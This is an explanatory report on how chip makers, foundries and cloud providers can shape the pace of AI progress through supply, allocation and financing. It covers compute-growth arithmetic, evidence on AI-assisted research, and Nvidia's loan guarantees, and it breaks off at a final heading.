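# The leverage of chip companies and cloud providers over the pace of AI progress and datacenter building

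## The companies that supply computing power for AI

Modern AI systems run on specialised chips, and AI developers depend on a short chain of companies that design those chips, manufacture them and rent them out from datacenters. People in the field call the computing power these chips provide "compute". Developers such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, use it mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by passing an enormous quantity of text, images or other data through a neural network and repeatedly making small adjustments to the network's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer a question, write a program or carry out a longer task. Both take a great deal of compute. The research group Epoch AI, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), estimates that about half of OpenAI's compute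 in 2025 went to research and training and half to inference.

Chips attract attention as a means of control largely because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. Anyone who gets hold of data, an algorithm or a trained model can copy it at almost no cost, whereas chips are physical objects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes compute an unusually good point of intervention. Outsiders can detect a large cluster of chips, an owner can shut users out of it, engineers can measure it, and very few companies make the parts. The paper mostly concerns what policymakers could do with these properties, but they also give suppliers leverage, meaning the ability to change what others can do with AI by supplying, delaying, watching or refusing something they cannot quickly replace. A control point is a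 stage of supply where few companies operate, so that a rule or refusal there affects many users.

Analysts usually compare AI chips in H100-equivalents, named after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, using the method described in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Google's TPUv7, for example, equals about 2.3 H100s. These figures are based on specifications, and real performance can differ. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

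### One chip, from design to use

An AI chip starts as a design, most often at Nvidia in California. Nvidia also writes CUDA, the software that lets programmers use its chips, which dates from 2006. Over 7.5 million developers use CUDA and the company's other tools, according to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2026. AMD sells competing chips, and Huawei is the main Chinese designer. Google designs TPUs and Amazon designs Trainium chips, chiefly for their own datacenters. Of these companies, only Google is near Nvidia's scale. It shipped 976,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, while Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google is also an Nvidia customer, and it now competes with Nvidia more directly because it has begun selling TPUs to other datacenter operators.

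Nvidia owns no chip factories. It sends its designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips filled TSMC's 5/4-nanometre and 3-nanometre lines in the second quarter of 2026. (The nanometre figures are names for generations of the manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.) TSMC's leading-edge rivals, Intel and Samsung, both brought 2-nanometre products to market before it did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Those products were a laptop processor and a phone processor, so they show technical skill but not that either company has spare capacity for large AI chips.

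The foundry in turn depends on the makers of its machines. Only the Dutch company ASML builds extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use light to draw the finest circuit patterns and cost around $150 million each. Ashley Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that ASML gets a disproportionate share of the attention. According to her market data, from about 2021, two Japanese firms, Screen and Tokyo Electron, made 96% of the tools that coat wafers with light-sensitive material, and the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research dominated several kinds of machine for adding and etching layers.

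An AI processor calculates so fast that it would spend most of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) solves this by stacking memory chips and mounting the stack right beside the processor. Three companies make nearly all HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Their ranking is less settled than the foundries'. Samsung's share rose from 15% to 33% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

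Advanced packaging then joins processor and memory into one working unit. TSMC does much of this itself, and specialist packagers such as ASE and Amkor do some of it. A processor without a packaging slot is as useless to a customer as one without memory. In a commentary for CEPA, a policy institute, Elly Rostoum lists packaging among the bottlenecks in AI supply, along with chip factories, HBM, power generation and grid connections. The scarcest of these at any given time limits output.

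Server builders such as Foxconn, Quanta and Dell put the packaged chips into machines. The standard large product in Nvidia's Blackwell generation is a liquid-cooled system with 72 AI chips, 36 general-purpose processors and the networking that connects them. Nvidia's direct customers are often distributors or these server builders, even though someone else will run the chips.

The owner of an AI chip is usually a hyperscaler, a company that builds and runs datacenters on the largest scale. The term chiefly refers to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) adds Oracle. All but Meta run large cloud businesses, renting computers to other companies over a network. Smaller owners include the neoclouds, younger companies that mainly rent out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money. CoreWeave is the best known, and TelecomTV's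 *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026) lists Crusoe, Nebius and Nscale among the fastest-growing. Neoclouds had only 5% of the cloud market in early 2026 but a considerably larger share of its AI business, according to analysts cited in Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026). Installing chips after delivery took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

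AI developers come last in the supply chain. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic was using about 1.2 million, mainly from Amazon and Google. The parent companies of Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab own huge numbers of chips, but the labs compete for them with advertising, search and, at Google, paying cloud customers.

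| Stage | Largest companies and their shares | What the share measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia 66%, Google 22%, AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% | AI computing power shipped by these five, Q4 2025 | Voronoi |
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | Sole maker | Lin |
| Foundry | TSMC 72.5%, Samsung 5.9%, SMIC 5.4% | Revenue from all kinds of chip, Q2 2026 | TrendForce |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | HBM market, Q2 2026 (rounded) | Counterpoint Research |
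| Chip ownership | Five US hyperscalers 71% (Google alone about 25%), Chinese companies about 5% | AI computing power owned, end of 2025 | Epoch AI, Epoch AI |
| Cloud rental | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16% | Revenue from all cloud infrastructure, Q3 2026 | TelecomTV |
| AI development | OpenAI 10–15% | AI computing power in operation, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |

TSMC's 72.5% share includes chips for phones and laptops, and its share of advanced AI chips is higher. The cloud market shares also cover more than AI, since AI services make up only about a third of that market. Ownership is a better guide to who controls AI chips, and it has become more concentrated since the start of 2024, when the five hyperscalers held 63%. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

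Google also appears at three stages, and would appear at a fourth if the table had a row for DeepMind. It designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else, rents them out, and builds AI models that compete with those of its cloud customer Anthropic. Google therefore has more ways to act than a company that is only a supplier, and its motives are more mixed.

### Four tests of leverage

A large market share is a poor measure of leverage taken alone. Four questions give a better one:

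1. How few suppliers are there?
2. How long would a replacement take?
3. What can the supplier see of its customers?
4. Does it have the legal right to act, and a motive?

A country's market share can be a misleading measure of its leverage. Japan had 88% of the market for wafer handlers, the machines that move silicon discs around a factory, but Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that several other countries already make it. American companies supplied 96% of chip-design software, but software crosses borders more easily than large machines do, and China has a substantial chip-design industry anyway.

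Those cases differ from EUV scanners in how long a replacement takes. Memory is also slow to replace. The main new memory factories will not start production until 2028, according to a Counterpoint forecast in IT之家's *三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026). This delay is a large part of why the present memory shortage persists. A partial replacement can come sooner. According to Epoch AI, Huawei was supplying Chinese customers with more computing power than Nvidia by early 2026, going by paper specifications, because tighter US export controls had interrupted Nvidia's sales there. Huawei still shipped only about 3% of the five main designers' total in late 2025.

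For a developer with rich partners, Nvidia, the dominant chip designer, looks easier to replace than its market share suggests. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had access to Amazon Trainium chips equivalent to around 500,000 H100s at a single campus in Indiana, and it also rents Google's TPUs. But TSMC, the dominant foundry, manufactures Trainium chips and TPUs as well as Nvidia's chips, so a developer can stop using Nvidia and still depend just as much on TSMC.

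Suppliers closer to the end user generally know more about who is using the chips. A foundry knows whose designs it is making but has little reason to know who will run them. A chip designer may know only slightly more, because its immediate customer can be a server assembler. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* has to allow for this when it estimates who owns the chips. A cloud provider has a contract with the renter and meters what the renter uses, but the renter may not be the end user. Microsoft, for example, rents some of its compute from neoclouds and then rents it to its own customers, so the neocloud that runs the chips may know nothing about those customers.

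Contracts and governments often limit suppliers' right to act. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) reports that SK Hynix gained less when memory prices soared in 2026 because it had signed long-term supply agreements, which set price ceilings, earlier than its rivals. A supplier that can't freely raise its prices under a contract probably isn't free to stop deliveries under it either. The Netherlands and Japan both restrict exports of EUV scanners and some older machines, so the state can refuse those sales whatever ASML would prefer.

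Nvidia is the clearest case of a company whose supply few others can match but which has very little motive to slow AI down. In the three months to October 25, 2026, its datacenter business took in $107.6 billion, about 93% of its revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It had also committed to $390 billion of future purchases of supplies and manufacturing capacity, and it finances some of its own customers. If Nvidia held back chips to slow AI down, it would give up nearly all its income while owing its suppliers for parts it no longer needed. It's hard to imagine it doing so without a government order.

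### Growth, distribution and use

Those with leverage over compute can change how fast the total grows, who receives it, and what the recipients do with it. Sastry and colleagues list these as separate policies: changing the overall pace of AI progress, redistributing AI development within and between countries, and favouring beneficial kinds of development over the rest. Most companies in the supply chain can affect one of the three much more than the others.

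The growth of AI computing capacity depends mainly on manufacturers. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Lower output from TSMC or the memory makers would reduce the capacity available, regardless of demand. Chip designers and cloud providers mostly affect how that capacity is distributed, because they choose which orders to fill when orders exceed supply.

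In 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and by then part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 datacenter in Memphis and part of a second site to Anthropic, a direct competitor, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents. The deal moved a large block of chips from one developer to another without adding any new ones. A cloud provider's refusal to serve a customer can also change who uses existing chips, because the next customer in the queue gets them instead.

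Use is the hardest of the three for a supplier to influence, because the same chip can do very different jobs. Meta uses its chips to train and run its AI models, and also to select the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram. Outside estimates suggest the split was roughly even in mid-2025, before Meta shifted its priorities toward advanced models. Meta needed nothing from Nvidia or TSMC to make that shift. An outside supplier could permit one kind of work and prevent another only if it knew what the chips were computing or had some way to limit it.

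Slower growth in the world's computing power also would not necessarily slow the leading developers at first, because they could outbid other buyers for a larger share. The five with the most computing power, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, together probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled that year, while the world's total tripled.

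## How the supply of chips affects the pace of AI progress

Developers can improve an AI model by using more computing power or by getting more out of the same amount. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute (the number of calculations the chips perform) multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a better network design, training method or other change lets a developer reach the same result with fewer calculations. If it doubles, a training run achieves a result that previously took twice as many calculations.

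Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by efficiency, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. If each grows threefold a year, effective compute grows ninefold. If physical compute stopped growing while efficiency kept improving at the same rate, effective compute would grow only threefold a year, which is half the original growth on a logarithmic scale. That scale suits the relationship between compute and capability found in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Multiplying the training compute by a given factor multiplied the length of the tasks a model could do by a roughly constant factor.

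The real rates are close to the made-up ones. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by the 3.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world's AI computing power gives a combined rate of about 11.6-fold a year. A freeze on chips would cut this to 3.5-fold. Chips and algorithms therefore contribute about equally, though the world's stock of computing power is only a rough proxy for what any one developer uses.

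### Better algorithms also take chips

A freeze would cost more than this if the search for better algorithms itself needs compute, and it does. Researchers mostly find out whether an idea works by training a model with it and another without it. Whitfill and colleagues describe the process with a standard equation from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and λ sets how much extra experiments help. The growth rate of efficiency is proportional to E^λ / A^β, so it can hold steady only if E rises fast enough to offset the rise in A. In the long run, efficiency grows at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops rising, efficiency's percentage gain shrinks every year.

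In the simplest case, both exponents are one. The table starts from threefold growth in both chips and efficiency, and shows effective compute as a multiple of its initial level.

| Years after the freeze | No freeze | Chips frozen, algorithms unaffected | Chips frozen, algorithms dependent on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 81 | 9 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 729 | 27 | 4.3 |

Most of the additional loss comes late. Researchers still gain about 2.1-fold from better algorithms in the first year, but only 1.3-fold by the third.

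The same equation implies that halving the growth rate of research compute would eventually halve the growth rate of a model's time horizon. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines the time horizon as how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and at half that growth rate it would double about every 14 months. Whitfill and colleagues also applied the equation to OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029.

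These delays depend on the strong assumption that compute for experiments is the only thing limiting algorithmic progress. An appendix adds researchers as a second input, and the delay gets smaller if their number (or the AI help they get) keeps growing while growth in compute slows. The evidence from the two model families is also thin, and the curve flattened a little for the largest models.

### What happens when deliveries fall

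Chip companies control new deliveries but have much less control over the chips already running in datacenters. If they halted sales, the number of chips in use would stop growing, but the existing ones would keep running.

If the stock of chips normally grows 2.5-fold a year, a year's deliveries equal 1.5 times the stock at the start of the year. Halving deliveries would reduce them to 0.75 times the starting stock, so the stock would grow 1.75-fold. If the stock normally grows 3.3-fold a year, it would still grow 2.15-fold with half the usual deliveries.

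If chip output were permanently halved but factories kept expanding at the old rate, the stock of chips after three years would be about half what it would otherwise have been. With the stock growing 3.3-fold a year, that is a delay of only seven months. Slower expansion of output does more damage because the loss compounds. A lasting shortage of high-bandwidth memory or of electricity for datacenters could have this effect.

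The stock would keep growing for years even if annual deliveries stopped growing. It roughly tripled in 2025, so that year's deliveries made up two thirds of the stock at the end of the year. Repeating those deliveries each year would raise the stock by 67% in the first year, 40% in the second and 29% in the third. Chips also get better. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projected that improvements per chip would contribute growth of 1.35-fold a year and larger production runs 1.65-fold. Its combined rate of 2.25-fold was too low for 2025, but separating the two factors is useful because a cap on the number of chips would not affect improvements per chip.

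Chips also take time to install after delivery. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation by then if installation took three months, or 12 million if it took six. If sales had stopped then, operating capacity would still have grown by between a quarter and two thirds as datacenters installed the chips they had already bought.

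Wear reduces computing power, but slowly at first, because nearly all chips are young after a long spell of threefold annual growth. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years. If sales halted and every chip lasted exactly three years, owners would lose about 8% of their capacity in the first year, 23% in the second and the rest in the third. If chips lasted six years, owners would lose less than 4% over the same three years. Whether a halt of several years would hold computing power level or sharply reduce it therefore depends on how long chips last, which nobody knows well.

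Epoch AI has estimated how long the leading developers could keep expanding their compute by outbidding other buyers. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their use every year while the total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as the supply of chips. Continued fourfold growth would then require annual spending on AI datacenters to more than double each year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A cut in chip output would therefore affect these two companies more directly around 2030 than it would now.

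### How much compute limits research

Inside an AI company, experiments compete for chips with the final training runs and with paying customers. According to Epoch AI, research took more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2024 and half in 2025, and most of the 2024 research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A shortage of chips would therefore probably reduce the number or size of experiments well before it prevented anyone from training a new model.

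OpenAI used less compute to pretrain GPT-5, released in 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of general data. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two reasons for the decrease: researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same compute, and OpenAI was short of chips. Continuing the earlier growth in pretraining compute would have required a training run of 10^27 operations, which Josh You of Epoch AI estimated would have tied up around half of the company's chips for three months. Chip supply limited the size of the model but did not stop OpenAI from releasing a new flagship.

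Economists ask more generally whether research labour can substitute for compute. A team with few chips might choose its experiments more carefully, or run small ones and extrapolate. But it might find that an idea has to be tested at nearly full scale before anyone can trust the result. The standard measure is the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of compute to staff when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above one, either input can largely replace the other. If it is below one, the scarcer input limits progress, and at zero, additional researchers achieve nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

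Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured compute in two ways and got opposite results. When they counted raw research compute, the elasticity was 2.58. Compute had become much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies responded by buying much more of it per researcher. When they counted the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Those models had grown so fast that each experiment was becoming more expensive even as calculations got cheaper.

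The second version seems closer to how the companies describe their own work, but its data are weaker. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used more compute for research than for final training runs that year. The level of the ratio would not affect the result if the ratio were constant, but when estimates for one company in one year differ this much, there is little reason to think anyone knows that it was.

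Later theory has mostly clarified what still needs to be measured. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes three activities in AI-assisted research that a lack of compute could hold back: doing experiments, running the AI assistants, and training the next model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models when AI can replace human research labour, but explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. A shortage of chips could still slow research even if AI could do all of a researcher's work.

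### Research by AI

The best recent evidence comes from AI companies' internal data. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and reported in November 2026 that the company's benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that Anthropic's compute grew over the period, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

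This is hard to reconcile with a model in which progress depends on compute alone, because progress could then double only if the growth of compute doubled. METR's statement about training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in Anthropic's experiment compute, but AI labour is the more likely explanation.

Hardware controls would have less direct effect on the pace of AI progress if algorithms improved faster. Suppose that chips and algorithms each triple effective compute every year, for ninefold growth in total, and that benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Doubling the pace at which scores rise would then require 81-fold annual growth. If chips still contributed threefold, algorithms would have to contribute 27-fold, and the direct contribution of chips would fall from half of all progress to a quarter.

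The change may not be so large. METR thought the true speed-up could be as low as 1.3 times, and its index covers tasks that are easy to check. Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures also show a smaller change. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of a similar index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, against Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for leading models since late 2024. That is about a sixth faster, though the periods differ.

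METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reproduces extracts in which METR reports no evidence that training or experiment compute would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though METR says it is not confident of this. Because Anthropic's supply of chips is growing very fast, the finding gives little idea of what would happen if the supply stopped.

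OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other limits ease. The number of experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in August, but the company's available compute had also grown, so the record can't be attributed entirely to its AI agents.

A November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), found that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of that gain may have come from researchers handing over different tasks, and staff still credited people with most of the central ideas behind the newest models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median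 answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its people. Hypothetical answers from 101 employees are weak evidence, but they suggest that agents could make up for a moderate loss of chips, and that staff would rather lose a given share of their colleagues than the same share of their compute.

The agents also run on chips. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the top tenth each used at least $23,000. The agents' working time per researcher had grown 11-fold in five months, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. If the supply of chips stopped growing, that growth could continue only if models became more efficient or OpenAI took chips from other uses. Half of OpenAI's compute serves customers, so it could double its research compute once by no longer serving them. That would replace about six months of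 new chips at its recent fourfold annual growth, but OpenAI would lose the revenue that pays for the chips.

OpenAI can move chips between smaller projects much more easily. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra model to more secure computer systems after finding signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, its allocation of chips to a class of training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. The restriction therefore did little to reduce research overall. A developer facing a chip shortage would have much less room to compensate in this way.

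### What the two sides predict

One reason to consider compute the best lever on the pace of AI is that a supplier can withhold chips, while ideas and data spread. Rostoum goes further in her CEPA commentary, calling compute "the binding constraint on frontier capability". If she is right, a lasting slowdown in chip supply should slow all leading developers, including those with the best AI agents, once they have run out of chips to reassign. Developers should also pay high prices for additional chips in the meantime, and they seem to be doing so. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in the early months of 2026, and thinks demand from OpenAI and Anthropic was the most likely cause.

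The opposing argument is that efficiency gains undercut any limit on hardware. Sastry and colleagues themselves list this among the weaknesses of governing AI through compute. If so, the leading models would keep improving after a freeze, and a developer whose chip supply stalled could stay close to its rivals. Any fixed level of ability would also take fewer chips to reach each year. If efficiency improved 3.5-fold a year, a model that needs 100,000 chips to train today would need about 2,300 of the same chips in three years.

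Nobody has frozen the supply of chips to a leading developer, so the first of these disputes remains open. The evidence from 2026 suggests that a freeze would slow frontier progress less in its first year than a freeze two years earlier would have, because AI labour now contributes more of that progress. The slowdown should grow in later years, as experiments and agents compete for the same chips. Efficiency gains are a more serious problem for anyone who wants to keep a particular ability out of reach, because a control that covers only the largest datacenters today would have to cover datacenters about forty times smaller within three years.

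## Chip designers and foundries: who gets chips and who finances them

TSMC has more influence than any other company over how many advanced AI chips exist. Nvidia has more influence over who gets them, when better ones arrive and, increasingly, which buyers can afford them.

### Who gets scarce chips

A company that can't meet demand can raise its prices until enough buyers drop out, or hold its prices and choose which buyers to supply. Nvidia has mostly held its prices. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is absorbing higher component costs to honour existing orders at the agreed prices. As a result, Nvidia expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72%. Demand still exceeds supply, so Nvidia must use something other than price to decide who gets chips first.

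Outsiders know little about how Nvidia decides who gets its chips, but they can infer something from its sales figures. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its datacenter products, up 71% from a year earlier. All other customers, including neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, up 195%. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of datacenter sales fell from 69% to 56% in a year.

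The sales figures are consistent with Nvidia favouring smaller customers, but also with the hyperscalers wanting fewer of its chips because they are making their own. Nvidia does have a motive to favour neoclouds. The analyst Daniel Newman, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*, calls them Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" on building up large customers that won't design competing chips.

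The evidence of favouritism is more direct for cloud providers. According to the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing*, the US Federal Trade Commission found that hyperscalers prioritised large companies they had invested in over smaller startups when allocating scarce chips. Nvidia has a similar conflict of interest, since it owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and several neoclouds.

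Governments also ration chips through export licences. Rostoum writes in her CEPA commentary that when the US government was considering letting the United Arab Emirates import at least 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, officials focused on where the chips would be, who would operate them and what obligations would come with access. Nvidia has little commercial reason to set such conditions.

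When chips are scarce, refusing them to one country mostly redirects them to other buyers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed older-generation products to China in the quarter to October, about 2% of its revenue, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s ‘selective’ funding*. The US Commerce Department issued new export controls in November. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors she still expected strong results because demand was far above supply.

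Redirecting production takes time, though. After the US government banned sales of the H20, a chip for the Chinese market, in April 2025, Nvidia switched its manufacturing capacity to other products. The government reversed the ban that summer, but TSMC's production lines were already full, and making more H20s could take nine months, according to Sims in *Trump briefly considered breaking up Nvidia to spur competition, then backed off*.

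### New products and the software that runs on them

A customer's place in the queue matters more when a new generation of chips is much better than the last. Nvidia (2025) advertised ten times as much output per megawatt from its Blackwell systems as from the previous generation. Real gains vary with the task, but an operator with a fixed supply of electricity has a strong reason to want the newest chips first.

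Customers are also putting new chips into use sooner after delivery. Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Blackwell. If Nvidia made one hyperscaler wait three months for delivery, the others could now be using their new chips for most of that time.

Nvidia could in principle slow all AI developers by releasing new chip generations less often. But it would lose a lot of revenue, since Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, and customers able to use Google's or Amazon's chips would have more reason to do so.

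CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, makes that switch harder because a company that has built its programs on CUDA has to adapt and retest them before it can use another designer's chips. *That Nvidia guarantee is not worth what it was* (Gioino, 2026) quotes the investor Joe Kaiser, who expects this difficulty to preserve Nvidia's hold on AI training for at least two or three years. That is one investor's guess, and the largest developers can afford to support several kinds of chip.

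CUDA also makes Nvidia's chips better collateral. *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (Lilly, 2026) explains that if a borrower defaults, a lender could repossess the chips and find another user, because so many companies can use them.

### Borrowing against a promise from Nvidia

CoreWeave's lenders face the risk that too few customers will rent its chips. In September 2025 Nvidia took on part of this risk by agreeing to buy capacity that CoreWeave can't sell, under a $6.3 billion order that runs to April 2032.

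A made-up example shows how such a promise supports a loan. Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of Nvidia chips, borrowing $800 million of that at 10% interest, to be repaid over four years. Its loan payments are about $250 million a year. If all the chips are rented, they earn $400 million a year after running costs. Nvidia promises to rent any idle chips at 60% of the normal rate.

| Case | Income from customers | Income from Nvidia | Left after the $250 million loan payment |
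|---|---|---|---|
| All chips rented | $400 million | None | $150 million |
| Half rented, no promise | $200 million | None | $50 million short |
| Half rented, with the promise | $200 million | $120 million | $70 million |

With Nvidia's promise, the lender is repaid even if the neocloud's sales forecast is badly wrong, so it can lend more or charge less interest. The neocloud spends the loan on Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia records the sale at once and pays out later only if the neocloud doesn't find customers.

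The buyer in the example still has to find $200 million of the purchase price. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Nvidia's equity investments help neoclouds cover the part that lenders won't finance. Nvidia owns about 10% of CoreWeave, and in March 2026 it announced a $2 billion investment in Nebius, another neocloud.

The actual CoreWeave order averages just under $1 billion a year, which is small compared with the $35 billion CoreWeave owed at the end of June 2026. Lenders therefore also have to rely on CoreWeave's other customers and the value of its chips.

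Nvidia has since made similar offers much more widely. In July 2026 it began offering to rent back unused capacity from neocloud partners at a fixed rate. By late October it had $32 billion of agreements with neoclouds, under which it sells them the hardware and shares in their rental income above a guaranteed minimum. These commitments take effect only once the neocloud has secured financing and has the chips running, according to finanzen.ch's *NVIDIA-Aktie* (2026). Nvidia therefore covers the risk of weak demand but leaves the risk of an unfinished datacenter with the neocloud and its lenders.

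### The Ohio guarantee

Nvidia's largest guarantee supports a datacenter campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build and own the campus, and OpenAI will rent it for 20 years. In July 2026 the press reported that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion. Nvidia's August filing with the US securities regulator limited the guarantee to $105 billion for the first 4.25 gigawatts (Avcioglu, 2026, *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*). Nvidia will pay nothing unless the guarantee is called on.

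*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) explains that the guarantee mainly protects the value of the site. Some accounts instead describe it as a guarantee of OpenAI's rent. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy must first try to find another tenant at the same price, and then try to sell. If it still recovers less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference. For example, if the minimum for one building were $10 billion and SB Energy could recover only $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion.

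OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for any such payment, but a company that has just defaulted on its lease may not be able to. A new tenant would also be hardest to find during a general fall in demand for AI computing, when Nvidia's chip sales would be falling too. The guarantee can end early if OpenAI earns a good enough credit rating.

In return, Nvidia becomes the exclusive supplier of AI chips for that capacity, with limited exceptions. Huang, its chief executive, said the first phase could bring in up to $200 billion in revenue, according to Cyprus Mail's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee* (2026). The exclusivity ties OpenAI to Nvidia more firmly than software does, because OpenAI couldn't fill the site with TPUs even if TPU software improved. Nvidia may also support the other half of the campus at its sole discretion, which gives it influence over whether and how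 quickly that half gets built.

Published totals for Nvidia's guarantees differ widely. Bank of America's analysts put them at $230 billion in August, according to *Nvidia's AI financing machine may survive Huang, but with less risk appetite* (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* counted up to $164.5 billion, but included other commitments such as promises to buy capacity. In its November accounts, Nvidia reported a maximum exposure of $118 billion, all but $13 billion of it in Ohio, and listed the $32 billion of neocloud agreements separately. Nvidia's figures are the safest to use because they separate the two kinds of obligation. Nvidia had not yet paid out on any guarantee.

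### The $500 billion plan

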